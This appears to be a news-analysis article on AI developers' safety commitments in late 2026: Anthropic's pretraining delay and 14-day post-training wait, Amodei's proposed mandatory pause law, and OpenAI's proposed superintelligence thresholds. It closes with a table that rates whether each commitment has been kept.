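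*Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when training starts. The delay wasn't new either, since Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in October, before selling its shares to the public. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The disclosure to investors makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. But rivals can't see the delay, and Irving expects them to ignore ambiguous evidence of this sort. METR's team might be able to confirm the delay.

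Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it may use the model for safety work but not to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. The law would also require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes his view that only legislation can ensure that everyone complies.

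Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by how well it predicts text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparison difficult. The proposal also sets no penalty for a company that breaks the rules, according to UA.News. It is the beginning of a stopping rule, but it has no agreed measurement and no one to enforce it.

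| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses training if its safeguards fall behind (2023) | Gone from the policy since February | Weakened |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators (September) | Six METR staff at work since October | Kept so far |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators (September) | Still a promise in mid-October | Untested |
| OpenAI resumes training only with better safeguards (September) | Training resumed after tests and repairs | Kept, by its own account |
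| The leading companies slow down (September) | Separate delays of days or weeks | Untested as a joint commitment |
| Signatories of the accord use outside checkers (September) | Anthropic has started | Untested for the group |
| Anthropic delays pretraining until it is satisfied with its safeguards (November) | Decision due in January | Untested |

The January decision is the easiest of these to check. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its progress on security and alignment falls short, but it alone decides how much progress is enough. It could publish that standard beforehand and ask METR to report whether the company met it.
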